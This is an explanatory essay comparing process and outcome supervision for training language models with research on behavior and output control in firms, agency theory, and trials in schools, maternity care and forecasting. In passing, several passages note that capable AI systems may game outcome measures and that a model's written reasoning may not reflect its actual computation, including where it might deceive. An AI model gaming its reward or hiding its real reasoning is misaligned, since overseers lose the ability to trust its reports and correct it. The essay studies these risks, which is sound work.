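# Supervising the Process or the Outcome of AI Reasoning, with Evidence from Organizational Control

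## What it means to supervise the process or the outcome

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of judging work and of training whoever or whatever does it. A judge evaluates each step of the work under process supervision, but only the final result under outcome supervision. In artificial intelligence, the terms describe how developers train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Management researchers study a similar choice in firms. They call it behavior control when a manager directs and rewards employees by what they do, and output control when the manager rewards them by their results.

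### One set of accounts, judged twice

A bookkeeper preparing a small company's monthly accounts collects the invoices and bank statements, records each transaction as a matching debit and credit, and checks that total debits equal total credits. A manager can judge the result by checking that the totals in the finished accounts match, or judge the steps by checking which invoice supports each entry and whether the bookkeeper picked the right account. If the bookkeeper posts a fuel bill to the postage account, the totals still match, so a manager who checks only the totals will miss the mistake, while one who checks each entry can find it.

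Auditors check both the process and the outcome. *AS 2301*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of American public companies, divides their procedures into tests of controls, which examine how a company prepares and approves its figures, and substantive procedures, which examine the figures themselves. Auditors may not infer that a control works because they found no errors in the figures; they have to test the control directly. They must also check the important figures, even when the controls are good. When checking the figures cannot provide enough evidence, as can happen with estimates from complex models, they must test the controls.

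Language models now do bookkeeping too, though not reliably. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at the close of a month. Accounting experts wrote a checklist for every task that covers only the final answer, and the grading program isn't given the steps. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

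One of their tasks concerns a law firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf. The model had to reconcile the firm's ledger of these advances with its general ledger and check that the firm had categorized each cost correctly. Muse-Spark-1.1 correctly reported that both balances were zero and therefore agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense instead of in the account for client advances, and the model treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. The model met 11 of the 24 criteria.

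Outcome grading caught this error because the experts knew about the fees and had put them on the checklist. The work would have passed a cruder test of the result, such as checking whether the balances agreed. The grade could not show where the work went wrong, so Benchek and colleagues had to read the record of the model's steps to find out. The model had found the relevant bills but never opened the document that settled how the firm should treat them.

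Decent steps can also end in a bad result. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had six models, all weaker than today's best, build a balance sheet from invoices, contracts and bank statements. One score compared the balance sheet the model reported with the correct one. The other did the same for a balance sheet that an ordinary accounting program computed from the model's own journal entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the model reported a correct one in only 7%. Three other models showed gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. The entries still had flaws. In one set of runs, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, which a judge who looked only at accounts and amounts would have missed.

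The two judgments can disagree in a third way, when actions that each seem reasonable add up to a bad outcome. In a merchant-returns task in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of models on banking work, four models each made eight attempts, and in 27 of the 32 they charged the customer twice for the same fees. They usually credited the customer with two refunds that already had the fees deducted, then collected the fees again as a separate charge. In 23 attempts this left the customer $344.20 short. Crediting a refund net of fees is reasonable, and so is collecting a fee, so a supervisor who looked at each action on its own might have approved them all.

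### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. Given a piece of text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by making a prediction, adding a token to the text and predicting again. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to check mathematical solutions, started from a version of GPT-4 that had originally been trained only to predict the next token.

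A model can write out reasoning before it answers or acts, which researchers call its chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model that has written down an intermediate sum can use it in the next line. Developers can also connect the model to tools, so that some of what it writes opens a file or posts an entry in a ledger.

A model trained only to predict text learns to continue it plausibly. To make the model solve problems, developers often add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Someone or something has to score the attempts, but nobody has to demonstrate the right solution. But the algorithm reinforces whatever the high-scoring attempts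 contained, including mistakes that didn't prevent a high score.

Some tasks are easy to score. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. For other tasks, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns to score the first one's work. They can use its scores as rewards in training, or have the first model write a hundred solutions and keep the one that scores highest. Either way, the reward model's mistakes affect the system that relies on it.

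An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels that record whether each step was right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. It defines the label for a step as recording whether the steps *so far* are correct. That wording matters for cases like the double fee, where the second charge looks fine alone but is wrong given the refund before it.

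Their study also measures trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. In one of their problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct answer of 12, so a judge of outcomes would give the solution full marks.

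Studies of process and outcome supervision differ in which model they supervise. Lightman and colleagues compare the two as ways of training the reward model. They did not train the model that writes the solutions on the reward model's scores, and used the reward model only to choose among its attempts. In some experiments, Uesato and colleagues also trained the solution-writing model on those scores. A good result in Lightman and colleagues' setup shows that a reward model trained to judge steps picks better answers, but not what happens when a model is trained to score well with that reward model.

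### A spectrum, with most systems in the middle

Few systems are supervised only by process or only by outcome. In a 2022 post, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research group that was building an AI research assistant, described a spectrum between the two. People build systems at the process end from steps they understand, and they supervise those steps directly. Systems at the outcome end are tuned as a whole, through training based on the quality of the final result.

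The two ends of the spectrum differ in the reason for trusting the work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They had no track record of very similar telescopes to rely on. By contrast, someone may trust the next move of a program that has won ten thousand games of chess without knowing why the program makes it.

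One of Ought's examples is an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. If developers supervise only the outcome, they train the system on business returns or another long-term measure, and it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. If they supervise only the process, they train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine each decision before anyone carries it out. An intermediate version imitates the human decisions but uses a separate predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good.

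Suppose the adviser recommends launching a product. An adviser trained on outcomes earns credit if the product sells, whether because of a sound plan, a lucky season or a misleading advertisement. An adviser trained on process earns credit if its plan persuaded the supervisor, even if the market then collapses. Outcome training can therefore fail when sales figures don't capture what the firm wants, and process training can fail when the supervisor can't recognize a good plan.

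Stuhlmüller and Byun favor supervising the process, in part because they expect capable systems to game any measure of outcomes. They concede that no neural network is supervised entirely this way, since training sets its weights by how well the whole network performs.

The spectrum doesn't correspond exactly to the technical methods. Reinforcement learning often rewards results, but it can also reward steps. A person who marks steps may be judging them by how the solution turned out, as Uesato and colleagues point out. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark each step of a solution and then judge whether the whole solution had succeeded. The reward depended only on that last judgment. Because checking the steps helps the model judge the whole, this training can improve the step marks too. A small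 model trained this way did well on a test of finding errors in reasoning. A developer who then used it to reward another model's steps would be supervising the process with a judge that had learned only from outcomes.

Accounts differ on whether process or outcome supervision is prevailing. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a shift from scoring final answers toward scoring steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes. Research on step scoring may have advanced faster than its use in training.

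### Three things that "the process" can mean

The word "process" covers several kinds of step. In Benchek and colleagues' logs, a single model turn could include a tool call, text for the user and reasoning. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise counts program edits, tool calls, visible reasoning and hidden scratchpads as steps that a reward might score. It helps to distinguish three of these when discussing supervision.

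**Visible actions** are what the model does in the outside world, such as opening a file, posting an entry or sending a payment. They leave records that a supervisor can compare with the rules.

**The written steps of a solution** are the work a model shows as part of its answer, like the lines of a proof or the schedule supporting an account balance. A judge can check whether each step follows from the ones before. The mathematical studies by Uesato's and Lightman's groups supervised steps of this kind.

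**Private reasoning text** is what a model writes before its answer, often hidden from the user. In the early mathematical studies, the reasoning and the solution were the same text, and "chain of thought" referred to both. Many newer models write their reasoning separately from the answer, so a judge can score one and ignore the other.

The boundaries are not always clear. In the law-firm task, Muse-Spark-1.1 put some of its reasoning into comments in code that it then ran. The comments contained the correct suspicion that the firm had expensed costs that belonged among the client advances, but applied it to the wrong clients.

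Most of a model's reasoning may take place in the activity of the network, and this text may not represent it faithfully. Uesato and colleagues thought this caution especially important where a model might deceive. A judge could therefore approve every line of the private reasoning without evaluating the computation behind it.

Behavior control in firms has clear counterparts to the first two kinds of step, since a manager can watch a bookkeeper work and read the workpapers. The manager cannot read the bookkeeper's thoughts, so management research offers little evidence about what happens when a supervisor rewards or punishes them. Experiments on models have produced different results for actions, written solutions and private reasoning, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

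The question is when judging the steps produces safer and more honest systems than rewarding the results. A safer system is less prone to harmful actions that the reward failed to rule out, and a more honest one reports more accurately what it did. This question differs from which method firms or developers choose, since they may choose the cheaper one, and from which method produces more correct answers. A method can be chosen and produce more correct answers while still being easy to game, meaning that the employee or the model can raise the score without doing the good work that the score should reflect.

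Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, rewarding outcomes where they can be measured reliably and completely, and supervising the process elsewhere. This is a sensible starting point, and similar in spirit to what the PCAOB asks of auditors. But it assumes that someone can tell a good step from a bad one, and that a model trained on that person's approval will learn to take good steps rather than steps that look good.

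## When firms monitor behavior and when they measure results

Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb for language models depends on how well a developer can measure outcomes. Management researchers worked out a similar rule for firms decades earlier, but theirs also depends on whether anyone knows which steps lead to a good result. James D. Thompson connected both conditions to how organizations assess work in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. William Ouchi summarized this connection in a simple table in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), and later studies built on that table.

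### Four kinds of work

Ouchi starts from the premise that managers can control work only by observing employees' behavior or its results.

Monitoring workers' behavior helps if the manager understands how the work produces the result. Ouchi calls this knowledge of the transformation process. Later researchers call it task programmability, which Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) defines as the degree to which someone can specify the right behavior in advance. A cashier's job is far more programmable than an entrepreneur's. Measuring results helps if the manager can do it reasonably precisely, cheaply, and soon enough to act on them, a condition called outcome measurability. The two conditions give four combinations, and Ouchi has an example of each.

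| | Managers know the steps to a good result | Managers don't know the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Behavior control or output control (Apollo program) | Output control (women's boutique) |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Behavior control (tin can plant) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

Ouchi gives the example of a tin can plant whose managers understand every operation. If the workers and machines all do what they should, a supervisor knows that the cans coming off the line are good without inspecting them, even though anyone could.

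In the boutique, by contrast, nobody can write rules that would make a fashion buyer successful, so watching one work is of little use. But the owner can see how far the shop had to mark down each buyer's leftover dresses, how quickly the stock sold and what profit it made.

A corporate research laboratory can use neither method, because its managers can't specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and the discovery's value may not be clear for ten, twenty or even fifty years. Ouchi's answer is clan control, in which the laboratory hires a few people whose long training has already given them the values it wants, then reinforces those values through seminars, society meetings and journal articles.

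The Apollo moon program could have used either kind of control. NASA could specify every step of the flight, and it could easily tell whether the flight had succeeded, because the capsule would either reach the moon and return or fail to. Ouchi argues that an organization with this choice will take the cheaper option, and that Apollo's managers chose behavior control because the cost of a single failure was prohibitive. Hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step, which was expensive, but less so than losing a crew.

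The Apollo case shows that a measure of results can be perfectly accurate and still come too late. Managers learn from output control what to change next time, so it suits work in which the firm can tolerate some failures. A boutique, for example, can survive a rack of unsold dresses and learn from it.

### What it costs to watch people work

Ouchi spent two years working with the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, including three managers, and bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored the parts and filled customers' orders had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. Ouchi wanted to know why purchasing, apparently the harder job, took so few people.

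A purchasing agent would send a description of a part to three or four manufacturers, compare their quotes, and place the order after considering each supplier's honesty and past performance. The agent didn't have to check whether a manufacturer was efficient, because an inefficient one would tend to quote too high a price. The agent's supervisor could supervise mostly by checking whether the agent had kept costs down.

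In the warehouse, a foreman walked the floor and watched workers pick and pack orders. He asked why someone was doing a job a certain way, moved people between tasks and confronted troublemakers. At the end of the day he compared what he had seen with a record of each worker's output.

Ouchi attributes the difference in staffing to how prices and rules work. A competitive price already contains a comparison between suppliers, but a rule is a standard that someone has to apply by observing the work, deciding what it is worth and comparing it with the rule.

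The headcounts overstate the point, though, because most of the 1,400 people were moving boxes, which someone would have to do under any system of control. Managers made up about 11% of the warehouse staff and about 14% of the purchasing department, so purchasing did not have fewer managers per employee. The saving in purchasing was that nobody in the division had to supervise the work of 3,000 manufacturers.

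Ouchi's example suggests that the warehouse could not have saved money the same way. He imagines a manager who tries to pay a price for each task. Many of the tasks have no market price, so the manager must invent one. He then needs standards for deciding when a task is finished, supervisors to apply them, and someone to divide the credit when people work as a team. Together these recreate the hierarchy he was trying to avoid. Measuring results was cheap in purchasing because competition among suppliers set the prices, and a firm without such competition has to pay for its own measurements.

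Monitoring also changes how people behave. Ouchi argues that employees dislike measurement more when it is more obvious, and that those who resent it do only what they must and so need even closer supervision. Sitkin, Long and Cardinal (2020) reviewed the field in *Assessing the Control Literature* and concluded that its frameworks give only a limited picture of how individuals experience the many controls they encounter at work. Ouchi's table has this limitation too, since it sorts jobs by what the manager can see and leaves out how the worker responds.

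### Paying for results means paying for risk

Economists studied the same choice through agency theory, which deals with cases where one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, and the two have somewhat different interests. For example, an employer wants more effort than the employee wants to give.

If the employer can see what the employee does, the theory recommends paying for the behavior, usually with a salary. If not, the employer can either buy information about the behavior, through supervisors, budgets or regular reports, or pay according to results.

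Paying for results encourages effort, but results also depend on luck. A salesperson can work hard through a recession and sell nothing. Investors can spread their money over many firms, while most employees have one job, so agency theorists usually assume that employees dislike risk more than their employers do. An employee whose pay depends on luck will therefore want a higher average wage. Eisenhardt describes the core of agency theory as a trade-off between the cost of measuring behavior and the combined cost of measuring outcomes and transferring risk to the employee.

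A standard formula puts a number on the cost of risk. Bengt Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, describes an employee who receives a fixed amount plus a share *b* of the measured result. The result equals the employee's effort plus a random error with variance σ². If *r* is the strength of the employee's dislike of risk, the employee values the uncertain pay at its average minus

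½ · *r* · *b*² · σ²

and the employer has to add that much to the average wage to keep the employee. (The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the employee's attitude to risk doesn't change with income.)

Suppose a salesperson keeps half the value of each month's sales, so *b* = 0.5. Counting in thousands of dollars, let *r* = 2 and σ² = 4, so luck typically moves the month's sales by about $2,000 in either direction. The premium is ½ × 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 1, or $1,000 a month. If recording the sales accurately costs another $300, paying for results costs $1,300. If inspecting the salesperson's work would secure the same effort for less than that, the manager should inspect instead.

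The employer could reduce the premium by offering a smaller share. A share of one quarter would cut it to $250, because the premium depends on the square of *b*, but the salesperson would also have less reason to work. In Holmström's model the best share is

*b* = 1 / (1 + *r* · σ² · *c″*)

where *c″* measures how quickly each extra unit of effort becomes more burdensome than the last. With the numbers above, one half is the best share if *c″* is 1/8. This would be true, for instance, if an effort that produces *e* thousand dollars costs the salesperson *e*²/16.

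The salesperson would then choose an effort of 4, which produces $4,000 at a personal cost of $1,000, a net gain of $3,000. An effort of 8 would produce $8,000 at a personal cost of $4,000, a net gain of $4,000. A manager who could see effort directly could ask for 8 and pay a salary that covered the personal cost. The net gain would rise by $1,000, so inspection would now be worthwhile at any cost below $2,300. Comparing only measurement costs and risk premiums can therefore undervalue inspection, because an employee who bears part of the risk also works less than would be ideal.

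If the employee doesn't mind risk, or if luck plays no part, the premium is zero. The choice then depends on whether behavior or results are cheaper to measure, which is close to Ouchi's original question. Agency theory also makes his categories less fixed, because a firm can pay to observe more of the work. Adding a layer of supervisors or a better reporting system can make behavior control practical for a job that was hard to observe.

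Studies give little support to the theory's predictions about risk. If the risk premium were the main consideration, firms in more uncertain businesses would tie pay less closely to results. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews the evidence. Of eleven studies of executives and stock options, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. In all three studies of sharecropping, farmers kept a larger share of the output where returns were riskier. Franchising, which ties a shop manager's income closely to the shop's results, was also more common in riskier settings.

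Prendergast's explanation begins with a construction company that runs projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most decisions there, monitors what the project manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows much less about Armenia, so it leaves most decisions to the manager there and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit, even though luck affects profit more in Armenia.

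Headquarters might well be able to see whether the Armenian manager is busy, but not whether the manager is doing the right things. It lacks what Ouchi calls knowledge of the transformation process, and in Prendergast's account this gap can outweigh the cost of risk. It also qualifies the worked example, since inspection at $1,200 a month is a bargain only if the inspector can recognize good work.

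Prendergast adds that the argument depends on a trustworthy measure of results. If the Armenian accounts are much easier to doctor than the Canadian ones, the company may do better to rely less on profit as a measure in Armenia.

### Salaries and commissions in 54 stores

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, combined Ouchi's conditions with agency theory and tested them in specialty stores. She approached all 95 in a San Francisco Bay Area shopping center and got usable answers from 54. The stores sold clothes, cameras, toys, shoes, cheese and sporting goods, and employed eight people on average. The managers completed a questionnaire, and in most stores one or two salespeople also answered questions.

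Eisenhardt wanted to predict how each store paid its salespeople. She counted a salary or hourly wage as behavior control and any plan with a commission on personal sales as output control. Most of the commission plans also included a salary, but commission always made up at least 30% of the pay. Clan control was hardly relevant because turnover was high and the stores did not select salespeople rigorously.

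She expected four conditions to make a salary more likely and measured each with several indicators. The F value in the table compares the variation in pay plans that a condition accounts for with the variation left unexplained, so a higher value is harder to attribute to chance.

| Condition that should favor a salary | Indicators | F value |
|---|---|---|
| The selling job is more programmable | Less service, simpler purchases, less time per sale, shorter training | 27.8 |
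| Managers can observe staff more easily | Smaller selling space, fewer employees, fewer salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
| Measuring each person's sales costs more | Fewer stores in the chain, private or family ownership | 4.7 |
| The business is more uncertain | More local competitors and higher failure rates for that type of merchandise | 3.6 |

All four conditions had effects in the expected direction. Programmability was by far the strongest predictor. Uncertainty was the weakest and was significant only at the lenient 10% level, which fits the mixed evidence Prendergast later collected.

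Together the four conditions accounted for 49% of the variation in pay plans. Using them, Eisenhardt classified 45 of the 54 stores correctly, or 83%. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61%, since 33 stores paid a salary. However, she tested the classification on the same stores she had used to develop it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. She also checked two rival explanations, the proportion of men on the staff and the price of the merchandise, and neither added explanatory power.

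The result for programmability has another possible explanation. Eisenhardt treated a job as less programmable if it involved more service and longer conversations with customers. But in a self-service shop, the salesperson has little influence over what customers buy, so a commission would reward almost nothing the salesperson did. Stores that offer a lot of service may pay commissions because selling effort matters more there, even if a manager could specify what good service involves.

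The larger limitation is that Eisenhardt recorded how the stores paid people, not how well they performed. She chose retailing partly because it is competitive, which should make stores adopt efficient practices. That is a reasonable basis for expecting the theory to fit, but it can't show that a store on commission would have sold less if it had paid salaries. In her 1989 review, Eisenhardt acknowledges that studies of this type assume people choose the most efficient contract, "although efficiency is not directly tested."

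The follow-up studies she reviews have similar strengths and weaknesses. Erin Anderson found that electronics firms were more likely to use their own sales force, instead of independent representatives, when individual results were hard to measure. In a laboratory study, Edward Conlon and Judi Parks found that people in the employer's role used less performance-based pay when they could monitor the worker. Both results support the theory's account of what employers choose. Eisenhardt's second study of retail pay, in 1988, complicated this account by finding that variables from institutional theory, which explains practices by convention and imitation, also helped to predict which retailers paid commissions. A firm may therefore use a pay plan because it is customary in its trade.

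### Whether one control replaces the other

In a 1985 study, Eisenhardt concluded that firms substitute behavior control and output control for each other. Commissions were expensive to administer in the small chains she studied, and those chains tended to be the ones where managers could supervise their staff closely.

Ouchi and Maryann Maguire had come to the opposite conclusion in 1975, when they studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that behavior control and output control were independent and had different causes. Managers used behavior control when they understood how the work produced results, so they could give instructions. They used output control when they needed legitimate evidence of performance to show others.

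Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Ouchi and Maguire looked at how managers control and evaluate people. A manager can easily monitor both behavior and output, like the warehouse foreman who watched his workers all day and then checked their output. Eisenhardt looked at pay and classified each store as either salary or commission, so no store could count as using both, even though most of the commission stores also paid a salary.

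Her evidence for substitution is also weaker than it first appears. She judged the cost of measuring sales by the size and ownership of the company, and ease of supervision by the size of the store and its staff. Small companies may run small stores, where managers would see more of the staff whether or not the companies were using supervision to make up for the lack of commissions.

Holmström's informativeness principle, a result from agency theory, helps show when each side should be right. Under this principle, an extra measure improves a contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing measure doesn't. His example is insurance against burglary. A break-in is evidence that the owner took too few precautions, so it makes sense for the owner to pay part of the loss. If precautions don't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss provides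 no further information about the precautions, and the owner's payment shouldn't depend on it.

The same reasoning applies to an employee. If a manager can see everything that matters about the employee's behavior, sales figures add only the effects of luck, and behavior control can replace output control. But if the manager sees only some of the behavior and the sales figures reflect some of the rest, the best contract uses both. Most jobs are probably like this. However, the principle assumes the extra measure is free, so a firm that has to pay for each measure might still use only the cheaper one.

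The size of an organization also affects the choice. Ouchi studied 78 department store companies in the 1970s and found that the larger ones relied more on output measures. Much of the effect came from their additional levels and departments. An executive several levels above the shop floor can't watch anyone sell but can read a sales report. Eisenhardt's larger chains were also more likely to pay commissions, which she attributed to the cost of administration. Ouchi and Maguire's finding suggests another reason: supervisors can pass numbers up a hierarchy in a way that they can't pass on their impressions. If so, a company might measure results to satisfy people at the top even where a supervisor could judge the work better by watching it.

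Software development is a harder test of these ideas because the work is complex and seldom routine. Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, surveyed 96 participants in 32 projects to build information systems. The amount of output control depended on how measurable the results were, as Ouchi would expect, but also on how much the project's sponsor monitored behavior. This suggests that the two controls are not fully independent. Clan control was not related to any of the conditions in the survey, so the study does not support Ouchi's idea that firms fall back on it when they can't measure anything else.

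Kirsch found that the amount of behavior control depended on a combination of monitoring and the sponsor's knowledge of systems development. Ouchi's table classifies work by whether the steps to a good result are known, but Kirsch's finding implies that this depends partly on the supervisor. If an experienced engineer and a finance director watched the same programmers for a month, the finance director might learn much less about whether they were working well.

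## Trials that rewarded people for process or for results

Eisenhardt's survey showed which pay plans shops chose, but not which worked better. To find that out, researchers have to judge some people on process and similar people on results, then compare what they achieve. A few have done this with maternity care providers and forecasters, and a set of school experiments allows a rougher comparison. Another study followed hospital staff for more than three years while an electronic system recorded whether they washed their hands. It shows how the effects of monitoring change over time, though it had no group judged on results.

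### Two contracts for maternity care

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) randomly offered maternity care providers in India one of two contracts. An input contract paid them for meeting standards of care, and an output contract paid them for their patients' health. The researchers checked both the care and the patients' health.

Both contracts reduced postpartum hemorrhage (severe bleeding after birth) by similar amounts, but payments under the output contract were four times as large. The input contract therefore looks more cost-effective, although this comparison covers only payments to providers. A health ministry would also have to pay inspectors, who may cost more if they have to check care as well as results. The ratio also depends on the rates set in each contract.

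3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, describes the results differently in its summary, *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*. It reports that hemorrhage fell by 28% under input contracts, with no such effect under output contracts. It suggests that providers responded less to output contracts because these carried more risk, as agency theory predicts.

Both accounts could fit the same data. If the estimated effect was clearly above zero for input contracts but smaller or less precise for output contracts, a summary could report an effect only for input contracts, even if the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. On either account, the output contract cost more and did no better than the input contract.

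The researchers also looked at whether skill mattered. An output contract exposes providers to luck but leaves them free to find better methods, and highly trained providers should be better at finding them. Under the input contract, providers did equally well whatever their qualifications. Under the output contract, Mohanan and colleagues write that those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better," which fits the theory but is weak evidence for it.

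### Paying pupils to read or to score well

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports experiments in three American cities, with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools. In each city, about half the schools, chosen at random, offered their pupils money. The Dallas schools paid for an input, reading books, and pupils had to pass a short quiz on each book to show they had read it. The schools in New York and Chicago paid for outputs.

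| City and grade | What earned money | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second | $2 per book | $14 | +0.012 | +0.079 |
| New York, fourth | Up to $25 per test | $139 | −0.026 | +0.062 |
| New York, seventh | Up to $50 per test | $232 | +0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, ninth | Up to $50 per course grade, every five weeks | $696 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

The last two columns give the effect on separate achievement tests that carried no reward. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4% of the others.

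None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. However, the experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 or more, and the payments cost so little that a smaller gain might still have justified them.

Paying pupils for outputs did little to improve even those outputs. On an end-of-year math test that counted toward their pay, New York's seventh graders scored 0.115 standard deviations lower than pupils in the unpaid schools. Chicago's pupils passed about half a course more than the comparison group, but this gain was only marginally significant.

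The one clear gain was in reading scores among Dallas pupils who took their tests in English, which rose by 0.173. The result held up when Fryer corrected for having examined many subgroups. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.118 lower, though this could be chance. They had read more books than the others, but over 40% of the books were in English. Fryer suspects that the English books the program paid them to read displaced the Spanish reading that the weakest of them needed.

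Fryer (2010), a working paper with the same title, concluded that rewards for inputs raise achievement and rewards for outputs do not. The published version is more cautious and calls its comparison of inputs and outputs speculative. That caution is justified because no city tried both, and Dallas differed from New York and Chicago in its schools and the age of its pupils as well as in what it rewarded. The size of the incentive is less likely to explain the difference in results, since a gain of 0.25 standard deviations was associated with about $14 in extra earnings for both a Dallas pupil and a New York fourth grader.

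Fryer's first explanation for why paying for reading might work when paying for scores doesn't is that pupils didn't know how to raise their scores. Researchers in New York observed twelve pupils and their families, and after each paid test they asked the pupils what they could do to earn more on the next one. The pupils wanted the money, and at one school they voted almost unanimously for a "law" that would give them paid tests every day. But every pupil found the question hard, and they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. In Dallas, pupils paid for reading only had to know how to read a book.

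The interviews support the explanation but can't establish it, and Fryer gives three others. Pupils may know that they should study but lack the self-control to do it for a reward weeks away. They may need something they can't supply themselves, such as a good teacher. Or they may regard test scores as mostly luck.

Fryer tested the explanation about teachers by comparing pupils whose teachers had better and worse records. Paid fourth graders gained more in math with the better teachers, but the pattern reversed in seventh grade. The explanation about luck fits the ranking of the results, since reading a book is the surest way to earn the money and a test score the least sure. But luck may not fully explain the results, because a pupil who knew that reading and homework raise scores on average would still have had a reason to do them. If pupils didn't know that, the explanation about luck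 becomes the one about knowledge.

Paying for results might still work if people could learn from the results what to do. However, in the model in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013), people also revise their view of their own ability after seeing their results. Those who discover that they are worse than they thought may then try less than they would have without the reward. Data from an experiment in fifty Houston schools fit the model.

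### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Psychologists have studied a milder version of the same choice by telling people that they will have to answer either for how they reach a decision (process accountability) or for how it turns out (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a field that had mostly come to favor process accountability. Experiments had linked outcome accountability to putting more money into failing investments and to less careful thought.

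In one of these experiments, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance on how to succeed. New York's pupils were in a similar position, with pressure to succeed but without guidance on how to do it.

Guidance helps only if it suits the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. In the simple tasks, each cue added to or subtracted from the answer independently, as would happen if every extra room added the same amount to an apartment's rent. In the complex tasks, the cues interacted, as when a parking space is worth a lot downtown and nothing in a village.

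Process accountability consistently produced better judgments in the simple tasks but not in the complex ones. De Langhe and colleagues found that it made people better at estimating the value of each cue separately, which is the wrong method when the cues interact. The effects also depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

Other results are mixed. A later study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit from process accountability. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports an eye-tracking study in which a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes. Choosing which projects to fund is complex, so complexity alone doesn't determine when process accountability stops helping. It may matter more whether people can get the right answer by weighing each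 consideration separately.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from results. Chang and colleagues ran one for ten months, randomly assigning 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of the two. Participants answered 137 questions by estimating the probability of events, such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory by a certain date, and could revise their estimates until the answer was known.

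Nearly everyone first took a 90-minute course in methods that had improved forecasts in earlier years, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group then received scores for accuracy, while the process group received scores for how they worked. Half of each process score was based on behavior that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the course.

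Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer and 25% to the wrong one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a justification from that group.

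| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Justifications that changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate. On a question with two possible answers, its score matches that of a forecaster who always gives 63% to the right one, compared with 59% for the process group. The difference between individuals in the two groups was even smaller, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it wasn't significant overall. Individuals in both groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones.

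The process group's justifications changed raters' minds more often, but these changes improved the raters' accuracy no more than changes prompted by the other groups' justifications did. So persuasiveness was a poor guide to which group forecast best. People accountable for both process and outcomes were individually about as accurate as those accountable only for outcomes, and nearly as persuasive as the process group. This is encouraging for ordinary workplaces, because most accountability systems already mix the two, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

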